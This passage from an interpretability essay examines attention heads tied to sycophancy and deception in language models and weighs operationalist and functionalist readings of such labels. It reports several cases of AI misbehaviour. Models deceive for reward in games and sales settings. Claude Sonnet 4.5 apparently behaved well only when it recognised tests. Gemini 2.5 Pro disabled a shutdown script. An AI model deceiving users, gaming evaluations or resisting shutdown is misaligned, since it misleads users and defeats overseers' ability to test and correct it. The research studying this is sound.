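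### One head, two directions

Pandey ran a third contrast on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the heads that ranked high for sycophancy and for judging facts also ranked high for opinions, but they wrote in a different direction for opinions. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The heads' average cosine between the sycophancy and factual directions was between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on the model. Between the opinion and factual directions, it was always below 0.14 in absolute value.

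Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so this is roughly what one would expect if the heads carried two separate signals. It rules out the simple reading that the heads always write "this is false". It also shows that a list of heads is incomplete without the directions involved, because a label such as "registers false statements" fits one direction in a head's output, and the same head may need another label for another direction.

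Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks had small and inconsistent effects on opinions. Gemma-2-2B leaned slightly more towards agreement, while Llama-3.3-70B agreed 6.5 points less often. Pandey therefore doesn't claim that the heads have a consistent role in opinions.

### Why removal can push either way

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found heads whose removal makes a model less sycophantic. They used multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly by itself but gets wrong when the user says, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They patched each head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it.

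Some heads would matter in this test merely because they pass on whatever answer the model has computed. To identify these, the researchers made a third version of each prompt, in which they swapped the letters of two answers and left out the user's opinion. This changes the correct letter without giving the model an opinion to agree with. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both comparisons. A few earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and the researchers call these opinion heads.

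Patching the four strongest opinion heads cut sycophancy on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the user gave a wrong opinion, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6 points. The heads also seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. Copying their output into an unrelated question only weakly pushed the model toward the first question's wrong answer, with about a fifth of the effect of copying the later heads' output.

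Chen and colleagues think that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion, because Pandey found them by contrasting wrong opinions with right ones. The user states an opinion in both conditions, so a head that registers whether the opinion is true will behave differently between them, while a head that passes the opinion on may behave much the same.

A made-up model shows how all these results can hold at once. It endorses a statement if the following score is positive and rejects it if the score is negative:

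score = L × (1 + 2O − 3E₁ − 2E₂)

The error heads E₁ and E₂ each write 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. The opinion head O writes 1 if the user believes the statement. The instruction head L writes −1 if the prompt tells the model to lie, which reverses the answer, and otherwise stays at 1. Removing a head means fixing L at 1 or any of the others at 0. For a false statement, the scores are:

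| | Nothing removed | Without E₁ | Without O | Without L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges the statement | −4 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| The user believes the statement | −2 | +1 | −4 | −2 |
| The prompt tells the model to lie | +4 | +1 | +4 | −4 |

The write-norm identifies E₁ and E₂, because O and L write the same thing for true and false statements. Searching for the head whose removal stops instructed lying finds L, and comparing prompts with and without an opinion finds O. Someone could call any of these heads a "lying" or "sycophancy" head, but they do different things, so removing them has different effects.

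The column for E₁ also resembles the Gemma-2-2B result. Without this head, the model defers to the user but still classifies plain statements correctly. E₁ isn't specific to deference, though. It carries the same information as E₂, and removing it matters only when the user's opinion has pushed the decision close to the threshold. Gemma's steady accuracy therefore doesn't show that the silenced heads control deference rather than knowledge. They may help detect errors, with other components providing enough backup in easy cases. The made-up model doesn't explain why silencing lowered sycophancy in Qwen3-8B.

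The result also depends on how the user applies pressure. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user proposed one. Several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting the user's. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) chose heads by another rule, the accuracy of probes trained on their activations. Steering those heads made models reverse their answers less often. Just before the second answer, the heads attended more to the words expressing the user's disagreement.

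### No common list for Llama-3.1-8B

Huan and colleagues and Pandey both studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B, but their papers don't list the heads needed to check whether they identified the same ones. Huan and colleagues name only heads 13.23 and 15.8 (layer first, then head), which stood out when they zeroed the heads of layers 13 and 15 one at a time. They print 15.8 twice, perhaps in place of a third head. Pandey reports that the two tasks share 21 of their top 32 heads in this model, but doesn't name them and didn't include the model in the test of instructed lying.

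Even two complete lists might share few heads without contradicting each other. Pandey's two main contrasts contain no instruction to lie, so a head that carries such an instruction would have no role in them. In the made-up model, L would be on one list and the error heads on the other.

Pandey's own tests also give different results for Llama-3.1-8B. When heads are ranked by patching instead of write-norm, the top 15 for sycophancy and the top 15 for judging facts have only 3 in common. That is well above the 0.2 or so expected by chance, but a much smaller overlap than 21 of 32. In Gemma-2-2B, the patching lists shared 10 of 15. Pandey says that patching reproduces the write-norm ranking in models of this size, but across all heads the two measures correlate at only 0.41 to 0.61. It would be safer to say that in Llama-3.1-8B many heads respond to falsehood in both tasks and a few of them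 have a strong effect in both.

### The ablation test at 70 billion parameters

In the largest models, removing the shared heads no longer had a clear effect. Pandey mean-ablated all 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B, about 1% of its heads. Sycophancy rose by 3.5 points (confidence interval −10 to +17), no different from the effect of ablating random heads. In Llama-3.3-70B, it rose by 3 points.

Two other interventions had effects. Patching the shared heads with activations from prompts in which the user was right closed about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, while patching random heads closed almost none of it. Projection ablation, which deletes the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey concludes that at this size the heads are sufficient to influence sycophancy but no longer necessary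 for it, because other parts of the model carry the same signal.

Redundancy is a plausible explanation, since other components often make up for ablated ones. But projection ablation reveals little about these particular heads, because it deletes the direction regardless of which component wrote it. One could look for backups by ablating the shared heads and then measuring which other heads have become important, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Until someone does this, the failed ablation is compatible with backups but isn't evidence for them.

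For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey gives another reason, which is that the model's sycophancy rate of 3.5% leaves ablation little room to change it. This would make sense if ablation were supposed to lower the rate, but it was supposed to raise it, and projection ablation did so by 27 points in the same model.

### Heads that outlast the behavior

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B started from the same base weights, but Meta trained the newer version differently afterward. Pandey reports that sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of heads ranked in the top 72 for both sycophancy and judging facts fell only from 57 to 51. The newer model has largely stopped behaving sycophantically, but by a mechanistic definition it still has a "sycophancy-lying circuit" of nearly the same size. Pandey says that the training masked the circuit without removing it.

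The two counts don't quite establish that the same heads persisted, because each comes from comparing two tasks within one model. We can't determine from them how many of the 51 heads were among the earlier 57. Most probably were, since the models share base weights, but a direct comparison would have been easy to report.

Deleting the direction makes both models more sycophantic, so in these models the signal works against agreeing with a wrong user. An honest assistant needs a signal like this, so the ablation results point to something more benign than the word "masked", which also suggests that a tendency to be sycophantic is still there. Training that makes a model more honest might well leave the signal in place and make the model rely on it more, which would explain why deleting it has a larger effect in the newer version. After the deletion, the newer model's sycophancy still only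 rises to about 30%, compared with about 50% in the older one, so the training seems to have changed something besides the use of this signal.

The heads also persisted when sycophancy increased. Zephyr-7B, which was further trained from Mistral-7B, is 3.6 times as sycophantic, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks was practically the same in both models (0.846 and 0.848). We can therefore infer very little about how sycophantic a model is from the presence of these heads.

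Pandey tested this more directly by training two models against sycophancy on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral-7B model and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Before and after this training, Pandey trained a probe to distinguish wrong users from right ones and tested it on plain true and false statements. The probe's score (0.5 is chance) went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled changed the score by at most 0.002. So the shared signal remained after training that greatly reduced sycophancy, although a probe can't show whether the model still used the signal in the same way.

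Counting how many heads stay on a list can also hide a change in the size of their effect. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads after training were already among the ten strongest in the base model. But the effect of the ten heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the original answer. The later heads that deliver the answer hardly changed.

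### Heads chosen where the reasoning turns deceptive

All the lies so far were either responses to instructions or not lies at all. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five settings in which a model has a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so:

- Bluff, a card game in which a player lays cards face down and claims a rank for them.
- A guide who earns more the longer an explorer stays in a maze.
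- A financial adviser who earns the highest commission on the worst product.
- A used-car seller who knows about hidden defects.
- A job candidate who can invent a better offer from elsewhere.

The program that runs each setting has access to the cards, the maze or the defects, so it can label a move as deceptive without a human judge.

The researchers tested four models that reason in writing before they act. To find where a model commits itself to deceiving, they cut its reasoning off after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They call a sentence a commitment juncture if adding it raises this rate by more than 30 percentage points. In one game of Bluff, the rate jumped when the model, after weighing its tactics for several sentences, wrote "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is…"

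To choose attention heads, they kept the reasoning up to each of these junctures and compared the deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model had also produced from there. They then estimated how much less likely the deceptive sentence would become if a head had its activation from the honest sentence instead. Doing this exactly for every head would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a head's activation by the gradient of the output score. On a set of Bluff games, they took the smallest group of top-ranked heads that cut the probability of the deceptive sentence by at least half. They used the same group for other Bluff games and for the other settings.

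The table gives the average reduction for the settings not used to choose the heads. The first results column is for the chosen heads with activations from the honest sentence. The next is for random heads from the same layers, and the last is for the chosen heads with activations from unrelated deceptive sentences.

| Model | Heads chosen | Chosen heads, honest activations | Random heads, same layers | Chosen heads, deceptive activations |
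|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 12.8% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 31.4% | 69.1% |

The heads clearly have an effect outside Bluff, and random heads have much less. The last column is a stricter control, which shows how much of the reduction comes from putting any foreign activations into these heads. In the two Qwen models, honest activations reduced deception more than twice as much as deceptive ones did. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has the largest reduction, most of that reduction also occurred with deceptive activations. A fourth control added an average direction from honest towards deceptive sentences. This should not make deception less likely, but it reduced the likelihood by 50.6% in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 11%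 at most in the three smaller models. The evidence that the heads carry something about honesty is therefore fairly weak for GPT-OSS-20B.

None of these controls separates deceiving from choosing a different action. The honest donor sentence follows from the same reasoning as the deceptive one but leads to a different action, such as recommending another product. Its activations may make the original sentence less likely because they carry the other product's name. The unrelated deceptive sentences come from other prompts, so they don't test this. A better control would use activations from a second deceptive sentence that follows from the same reasoning but leads to a different deceptive action.

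The percentages describe the average probability per token of one exact sentence. If that average halves for a sentence of 20 tokens, the whole sentence becomes about a million times less likely (2²⁰), but the model can still deceive using different words. Merrill and Srivastava tested the behavior itself in R1-Distill Qwen-7B. They computed the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the chosen heads and added it while the model wrote the next 50 tokens. The share of continuations that ended in deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, with a drop in every setting. These results are better evidence than the sentence probabilities, although the test used only ten starting points per setting. The researchers expect stronger steering to have a larger effect, since the model could switch back to deception after the 50 tokens.

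These heads can't have been labelled for responding to an instruction to lie, as the heads found by Huan and colleagues might have been, but the settings are ambiguous in other ways. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide misread the map. In the car sale, the seller has to choose between actions named "disclose issue" and "conceal issue", which puts the idea of concealment in the prompt. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels track actions and not intent, so these tests alone don't show whether the heads contribute to strategic deception.

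## Operationalism, on which a label means a test result

Huan and colleagues searched for heads whose removal stops a lie, and Pandey searched for heads that write something different when a statement is false. Both connected the heads they found with lying, although removing the two sets of heads had opposite effects. An operationalist would say these results can't conflict, because each label means only that a head passed a particular test, and the tests were different.

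### Length by rod and by light

The view goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who worked at pressures so high that all existing gauges broke down, so he had to develop new ways to measure pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, the other main influence on his thinking was Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein had shown that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for two distant events until someone specifies how to judge it. Bridgman thought physicists should have noticed this long before Einstein.

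In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman proposed that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. To measure a house, one lays a rod against it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod to the mark, and counts how many times it fits. This is impractical for a large piece of land, so surveyors measure a short base line with a tape, sight on distant points from both ends, and calculate the distances from the angles. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclidean geometry.

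Bridgman called the first concept tactual and the second optical, and held that, strictly, they should have different names. People can use one word for both because nobody has detected a difference between the results where both methods work. He regarded this as a convenience, since more accurate measurements might later reveal a difference.

Nobody could lay down a measuring rod beyond the earth, so astronomers had only optical methods and could not check them against measurements made with a rod. Bridgman concluded that the distance to a remote star and the distance to a goal post are conceptually different kinds of thing.

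### Labels that name their test

The term "induction head" has a similar history. In small attention-only models, researchers could compare a head's test scores with its weights, and the two agreed well. In large models they mostly have only the test scores. An operationalist would define the label by the test alone:

h is an induction head (A, t) if and only if score_A(h) ≥ t

Here h is a head, t is a threshold, and A is a full description of the test, including the model and training step, the length of the random sequence, the number of repetitions, and how the score is scaled.

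Olsson and colleagues described two heads in their largest model, one that copies repeated text and one that helps with translation. With a threshold of 0.8, a prefix-matching test selects only the translation head and a copying test selects only the other one. Two researchers who each used a different one of these tests would publish different lists of induction heads. Under operationalism, both lists would be correct. The researchers would disagree only if they ran the same test on the same model and got different results, and then one of them probably made a mistake or used too few random sequences.

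Labels defined by a test result are easy to replicate. With a stated threshold, readers can also see when a head only just missed the list, which matters because induction scores vary continuously.

Such a label also has the advantage of implying nothing about mechanism. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals with what each method could establish. For roughly half of the claims, readers could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supported, for instance when a paper described a patching result by saying that a component "encodes" something. The figure is rough because they judged the strength of a claim largely by its verbs, which some researchers use loosely. They blame immature terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

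But a definition in a methods section only helps people who read and remember it. Pandey defines "lying" as used in the name "sycophancy-lying circuit", but most people who hear the name will not have read the definition. Bridgman warned that the convenience of a shared name may be "purchased at too high a price in terms of unambiguity". By that standard, a duller name such as "true-versus-false heads" would have been better.

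Narrow definitions also leave more for experiments to discover. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating the heads with the highest induction scores did far more damage in some models than in others. This is informative because the score and the effect of ablation are separate measurements. If a head counted as an induction head only when ablating it had a large effect, induction heads would matter by definition.

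Bridgman had a similar worry about the electron. Physicists had calculated its diameter from the equations of electrodynamics, so they couldn't use that diameter to test whether the equations hold at such a small scale. Chang considers this concern central to Bridgman's thought. The more quantities scientists can measure independently, the more relationships between them they can test.

### Too many concepts

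The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would produce endless concepts of length, temperature and everything else, whereas science aims at a simple, unified account. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, for example, an experimenter can ablate with zeros, averages or values from another input, can ablate whole heads or single connections, and can distinguish between positions in the sentence or not. These choices give 12 kinds of faithfulness, and the choice of how many sentences to average over adds more. If each kind is a separate concept, as Bridgman's rule implies, two papers on the faithfulness of the same circuit may be about different things.

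Bridgman's own practice was less extreme than his rule. He remarked that a complete description of measuring with a rod would include the rod's path and acceleration between placements. Physicists leave these out because experience shows that they make no difference. An interpretability researcher can likewise leave out the random seed if changing it doesn't affect the scores, but has to include the number of sentences used for mean ablation, because Miller and colleagues found that it affects the score. Experiments therefore determine how many concepts are needed, and most of the possible ones never need names.

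Having a separate concept for each test is sometimes an improvement. Yin and Steinhardt treated induction scores and function-vector scores as measures of different properties, even though the scores are correlated, and found that the heads that scored highest on each had different effects on few-shot accuracy.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue. Depending on the experimenter's choices, the method may produce one broad feature or several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this looks like a problem only if you assume a network has a single true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. An operationalist would agree that the two sets of features don't conflict, but would not require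 either set to explain anything.

Hempel's objection is still partly right. Bridgman allows two tests to share a name if their results agree wherever both apply. But as Chang notes, if meaning is nothing more than measurement, operationalists can't tell whether two agreeing tests measure one thing or two things that happen to occur together.

### Whether a test can be wrong

If a test defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the test measures that concept correctly. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this objection in 1972, and it applies to interpretability too. Olsson and colleagues left the start-of-sequence token out of their copying test and described some of the resulting scores as anomalously low. A strict operationalist couldn't call those scores anomalous, because if the test defines "copying", a head that scores low copies little.

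The strict operationalist can reply that some tests are more useful than others, even if none is false. A copying score that is related to what heads do on real text is more useful than one that isn't. This is a reasonable way to choose between tests, but it doesn't quite capture what Olsson and colleagues meant, which seems to be that the heads were copying and the test had failed to show it.

Psychologists used a more flexible version of operationalism. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something to measure in his experiments. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whom Chang quotes, argues that such definitions were partial and temporary. Scientists used them to specify which measurements they currently took as signs of hunger, and could revise them.

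Chang uses an 18th-century example to show that the reason to think a definition is wrong, and so to revise it, doesn't have to come from a theory. The potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of kilns in which ordinary thermometers failed. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a scale on the amount of shrinkage. To convert it into degrees Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver, which could be measured over part of each scale's range. The result for one furnace was 21,877°F.

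The chemist John Daniell objected that these figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of a full red heat. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, with little more fuel or air. He relied only on common knowledge about heating and melting, not on a rival temperature scale.

Researchers can criticize the random-token test in the same way, without knowing how any head works. Variengien's low-scoring heads depended on distant text. Nobody could say what the heads were doing with that text, but the dependence was a reason to suspect that the test misses something.

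This reply works, but it requires giving up the claim that a label means nothing more than a test result. Bridgman later conceded that the claim went too far when taken out of context, and Chang also thinks it too restrictive. The advice to state one's measurements is still good, but people can follow it while holding almost any view about what labels mean.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

The third objection is the most serious for safety. A score measures a model's behavior on the test inputs, but people usually want to know what the model will do with other inputs. Bridgman accepted this consequence. He wrote that concepts are undefined outside the range of actual experiment, and that any statement about what lies beyond that range is an extrapolation that only future experiments can justify.

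The one-token head and the two-token head from the earlier example both have an induction score of 1.00, but they behave differently when the text contains both "Anna Smith" and "Ben Smith". The label "scores above 0.9 on repeated random tokens" gives no reason to expect this difference. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same. You can't tell them apart without a magnet.

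An operationalist can answer that the label was never meant to support predictions by itself. If heads that did well on test A have also done well on test B in a dozen models, we can reasonably expect the same in the next one. This is ordinary statistical inference and requires no view about mechanisms.

Researchers could also extend a label gradually, as Wedgwood tried to do with silver. They might start with random tokens, then use random text containing some real phrases, and finally use ordinary documents, checking at each step whether the old and new tests still select the same heads. Chang considers well-defined operations the most secure way to extend a concept to new conditions, but Wedgwood's implausible temperatures show that a chain of overlapping tests can still give badly wrong results.

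Statistical inference of this kind is reliable only as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, and we can't tell from test scores alone which ways those are. Joshi and colleagues list several failures outside the original test inputs. Edits to a model's stored facts stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that had been accurate became unreliable on different data. A mechanistic definition has an advantage here, as it did with the two induction heads, but only if its account of the mechanism is correct.

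### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers first choose a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that can be measured on current models and tracks progress towards that goal.

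In one of its examples, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. To reduce this awareness, researchers built a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

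Parts of this approach are close to Bridgman's. The Google DeepMind team warns against validating a result purely in the terms of interpretability. The team would consider it weak evidence that a feature is "causally meaningful" and has top examples that suggest awareness of being tested. Better evidence would be that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail. The second description covers how the researchers made the vector and what happened when they used it, without naming anything the vector is supposed to represent.

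The team also regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, because it was unclear what a somewhat smaller error meant. The team objected that success on this measure was not connected to any goal it cared about. Reconstruction error is still well defined, so Bridgman would have had no operationalist objection to it.

The team's disagreement with operationalism is clearer in its discussion of bad proxies. It imagines a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". This detector would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on actual strategic deception. A strict operationalist who had defined deception by the benchmark couldn't call this a failure, but the team can because it assumes that strategic deception is something more than any current test for it. The team also advises researchers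 to change a proxy that stops tracking the goal. This approach is much closer to Tolman's provisional definitions than to Bridgman's original rule.

The team also asks about causes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the researchers wanted to know whether the behavior was really misaligned. They read the model's written reasoning and hypothesized that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its math problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They were using a test result to investigate what had caused the behavior, and two models could have disabled the script equally often for different reasons.

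Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail on the real goal. They mention probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed on data unlike their training data. The Google DeepMind team cites similar results as a reason to work less on sparse autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues take the results to show that the training data did not determine which features should generalize, and that researchers could have predicted the failure.

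This is the third objection again, and it seems correct, but the standard is hard to meet. Joshi and colleagues say that guarantees about what would have happened under a different intervention are exceptionally difficult to obtain. Their advice to keep looking for ways a proxy and a goal could differ is a weaker substitute that people can follow.

In one of the team's favorite proxy tasks, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The investigators had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The team admits it is unclear whether these solutions would work on a model that had acquired a hidden goal in some other way.

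## Functionalism, on which a label means a causal role

An operationalist gives the one-token head and the two-token head the same label because they have the same induction score. A functionalist can give them different labels because the two heads depend on different information. For a functionalist, a label describes a causal role, which includes both what causes a state and what the state causes.

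Functionalism began as a theory of the mind. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain is a state with a certain causal role, rather than a kind of behavior or a particular process in the brain. Injury usually causes pain, and pain, together with a person's beliefs and desires, causes wincing, worry and attempts to make it stop. David Lewis later proposed a general method for defining mental states, which starts with what everyone accepts about how pain, fear, belief and other states cause one another. It then defines each state as whatever fills its role in those causal relations.

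Putnam's best-known argument was that very different bodies can fill the same role, which philosophers call multiple realizability. An octopus can presumably feel pain, though its nervous system has little in common with ours, so pain can't simply be a state of the human brain. Different mechanisms in language models can also fill the same role. Olsson and colleagues built models that need no previous-token head, and a functionalist can say these models still have induction heads because the heads' keys carry the right information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which an algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

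### A machine that looks up its answers

Functionalism is easy to confuse with behaviorism, the view that a mental state is only a disposition to behave in certain ways. A standard objection to behaviorism is that behavior depends on several mental states at once. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if they know what it is and don't mind owing a favor for it. A functionalist can define the desire partly by its connections to these other mental states, but a behaviorist can't.

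Ned Block gave a different argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose programmers list every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and store the list in a machine. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its next sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints the sentence that follows. It repeats this for each new sentence the person types.

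Nobody could build this machine, because even with only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 50 turns, the table would have 10¹⁵⁰ branches, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the argument only depends on the machine being possible in principle. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

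A functionalist can agree with Block about the machine. A belief combines with many different desires to produce many different actions, but the machine has only a record of the conversation so far, and no states that combine like this. Block criticizes functionalism, though. He imagines a body operated by a crowd of tiny people who together reproduce the causal organization of a human mind, and doubts that the body would have a mind of its own.

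In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami replies that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with Block's description of the machine as able to answer any remark as sensibly as a person would.

If everyone measured induction on the same thousand random sequences, a component could get a perfect score by storing them. A functional definition would exclude that component, but only if the definition covers some of what happens inside it. A role defined only by a component's inputs and outputs is hardly different from a behavioral definition, while a role defined by every connection would fit just one network. Functionalists have to choose a level of detail in between, and functionalism doesn't specify which.

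### What a part does and what it is there for

"Function" has two meanings that are easy to mix up. In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to whichever ability of the whole system we want to explain. If we want to explain how blood circulates, the heart's function is to pump it.

Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan instead defined a part's function by its history, as the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts exist because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, not by making a thumping noise. This account makes it easy to describe a part as malfunctioning, because a stopped heart still has the function of pumping even though it no longer contributes to circulation.

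Training resembles selection, because it changes a model's weights in ways that reduce its loss. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the copy suppression head, lowers the loss on general text but makes the right answer less likely on IOI sentences. On the historical account, its function is copy suppression in both cases, even though this hurts the model's prediction on IOI sentences. On Cummins's account, the head has a function in predicting general text but none in picking the right name.

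The accounts can also disagree about a component that training shaped for one job but that now does another. Yin and Steinhardt found heads that behaved like induction heads early in training and later became function-vector heads. Cummins would consider only what such a head contributes in the finished model. Wright and Millikan would have to decide which part of training matters, because induction presumably reduced the loss at first and carrying information about the task did so later. If only recent selection counts, the two accounts will often agree.

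Modern training complicates this history. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that pretraining and later tuning have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as selection. Suppose pretraining produced a head that tracks what characters in stories believe, and later training left the head unchanged but altered other layers so that the model now uses the head's output to mislead people. On Cummins's account, misleading people is now part of the head's function, though on a historical account its function may still be to follow stories.

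### Harding's conditions for representation

Many labels imply that a component represents something, such as the falsity of a statement. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use "feature" both for the part of the model that does the representing and for the property it represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. A claim about representation has to connect the two, and Harding proposes three conditions for doing so:

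1. Information. The activations carry information about the property. A successful probe is enough to establish this.
2. Use. The model uses that information for the task. To test this, one removes the information from an activation while leaving everything else in it unchanged. The output should get worse.
3. Misrepresentation. The activation must be able to get the property wrong. When it does, correcting it should improve the output.

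Harding's example is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT, an early Google language model, classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical.

"Leaving everything else unchanged" is a demanding requirement. In "The man with the children ___ at us", a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave". An intervention that deletes the information that "man" is singular might also damage information about the sentence's structure. The model would then fail, but its failure wouldn't show that it had been using the number information. Harding therefore also wants probes for other properties to give the same results before and after the intervention.

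The conditions are helpful for thinking about the heads that Pandey labelled. Those heads write something different for false statements, so they meet the first condition. Zeroing them made Gemma-2-2B agree with more wrong users, which fits the second. But it made Qwen3-8B agree with fewer, so if the task is to correct mistakes, the output improved and the heads fail the test. (Zeroing is much cruder than the intervention Harding describes.)

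The third condition suggests a new experiment. In cases where the model agrees with a wrong user, researchers could set the heads' outputs to what the heads normally write for a false statement. If the model then disagrees, the heads had probably failed to register the mistake. If it still agrees, they may have registered it correctly while something else made the model defer. Pandey originally asked which of these happens.

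*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the claims less general. Head 10.7 illustrates the problem. It does the same thing on general text and on IOI sentences, but by Harding's test it would represent the predicted word only on general text, because using that information makes the output worse on IOI sentences. The misrepresentation condition seems more worth keeping, because it can distinguish two explanations of the same error. Harding presents all three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

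### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that a component is relevant to a behavior, but the same result may fit several accounts of what the component does.

When researchers briefly silence a brain region that zebra finches use for singing, the song falls apart immediately. When they destroy the region permanently, the birds have trouble singing at first but recover. The sudden silencing apparently also disrupts the regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much the song depends on the region itself. In transformers, backup heads can cause the opposite error by making a component look less important than it is.

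Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating what operation it performs and then predicting where an intervention should have an effect, which quantities should change, and which should not. For example, if the heads whose removal stopped Llama-3.1-8B from lying carry the instruction to lie, removing them should delete that instruction from later positions but leave the information about the true answer intact.

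An account of causal roles also has to describe how the roles relate to each other. In one experiment, mice had to wait before making a movement, and a motor area on both sides of the brain kept the plan active during the wait. Silencing the area on one side disturbed its activity, but the activity quickly recovered. Silencing both sides disrupted the activity for the rest of the wait. Each side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Describing each side separately would have missed this relationship.

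### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a mathematical version of the idea that a role consists in such relationships. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Causal Abstraction*. The method starts with a simple algorithm, written as variables computed from one another. A map then assigns each variable its own part of the network and translates the activations there into values of the variable. Some parts of the network may not be assigned to any variable.

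The main test is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel. The researcher picks a base input and a source input. The algorithm runs on the base input, except that one variable takes the value it would have on the source input. The network runs on the base input too, with the matching activations copied from the source run. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the two outputs should agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is

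accuracy = (interventions where the outputs agree) / (interventions tried)

For example, two algorithms can compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1.

- Algorithm A computes P, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and Q, which is 1 if both are. It outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0.
- Algorithm B computes R, which is 1 if only a is 1, and S, which is 1 if only b is 1. It outputs 1 if R or S is 1.

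Now take a small network with two hidden numbers,

h₁ = 10a + 11b

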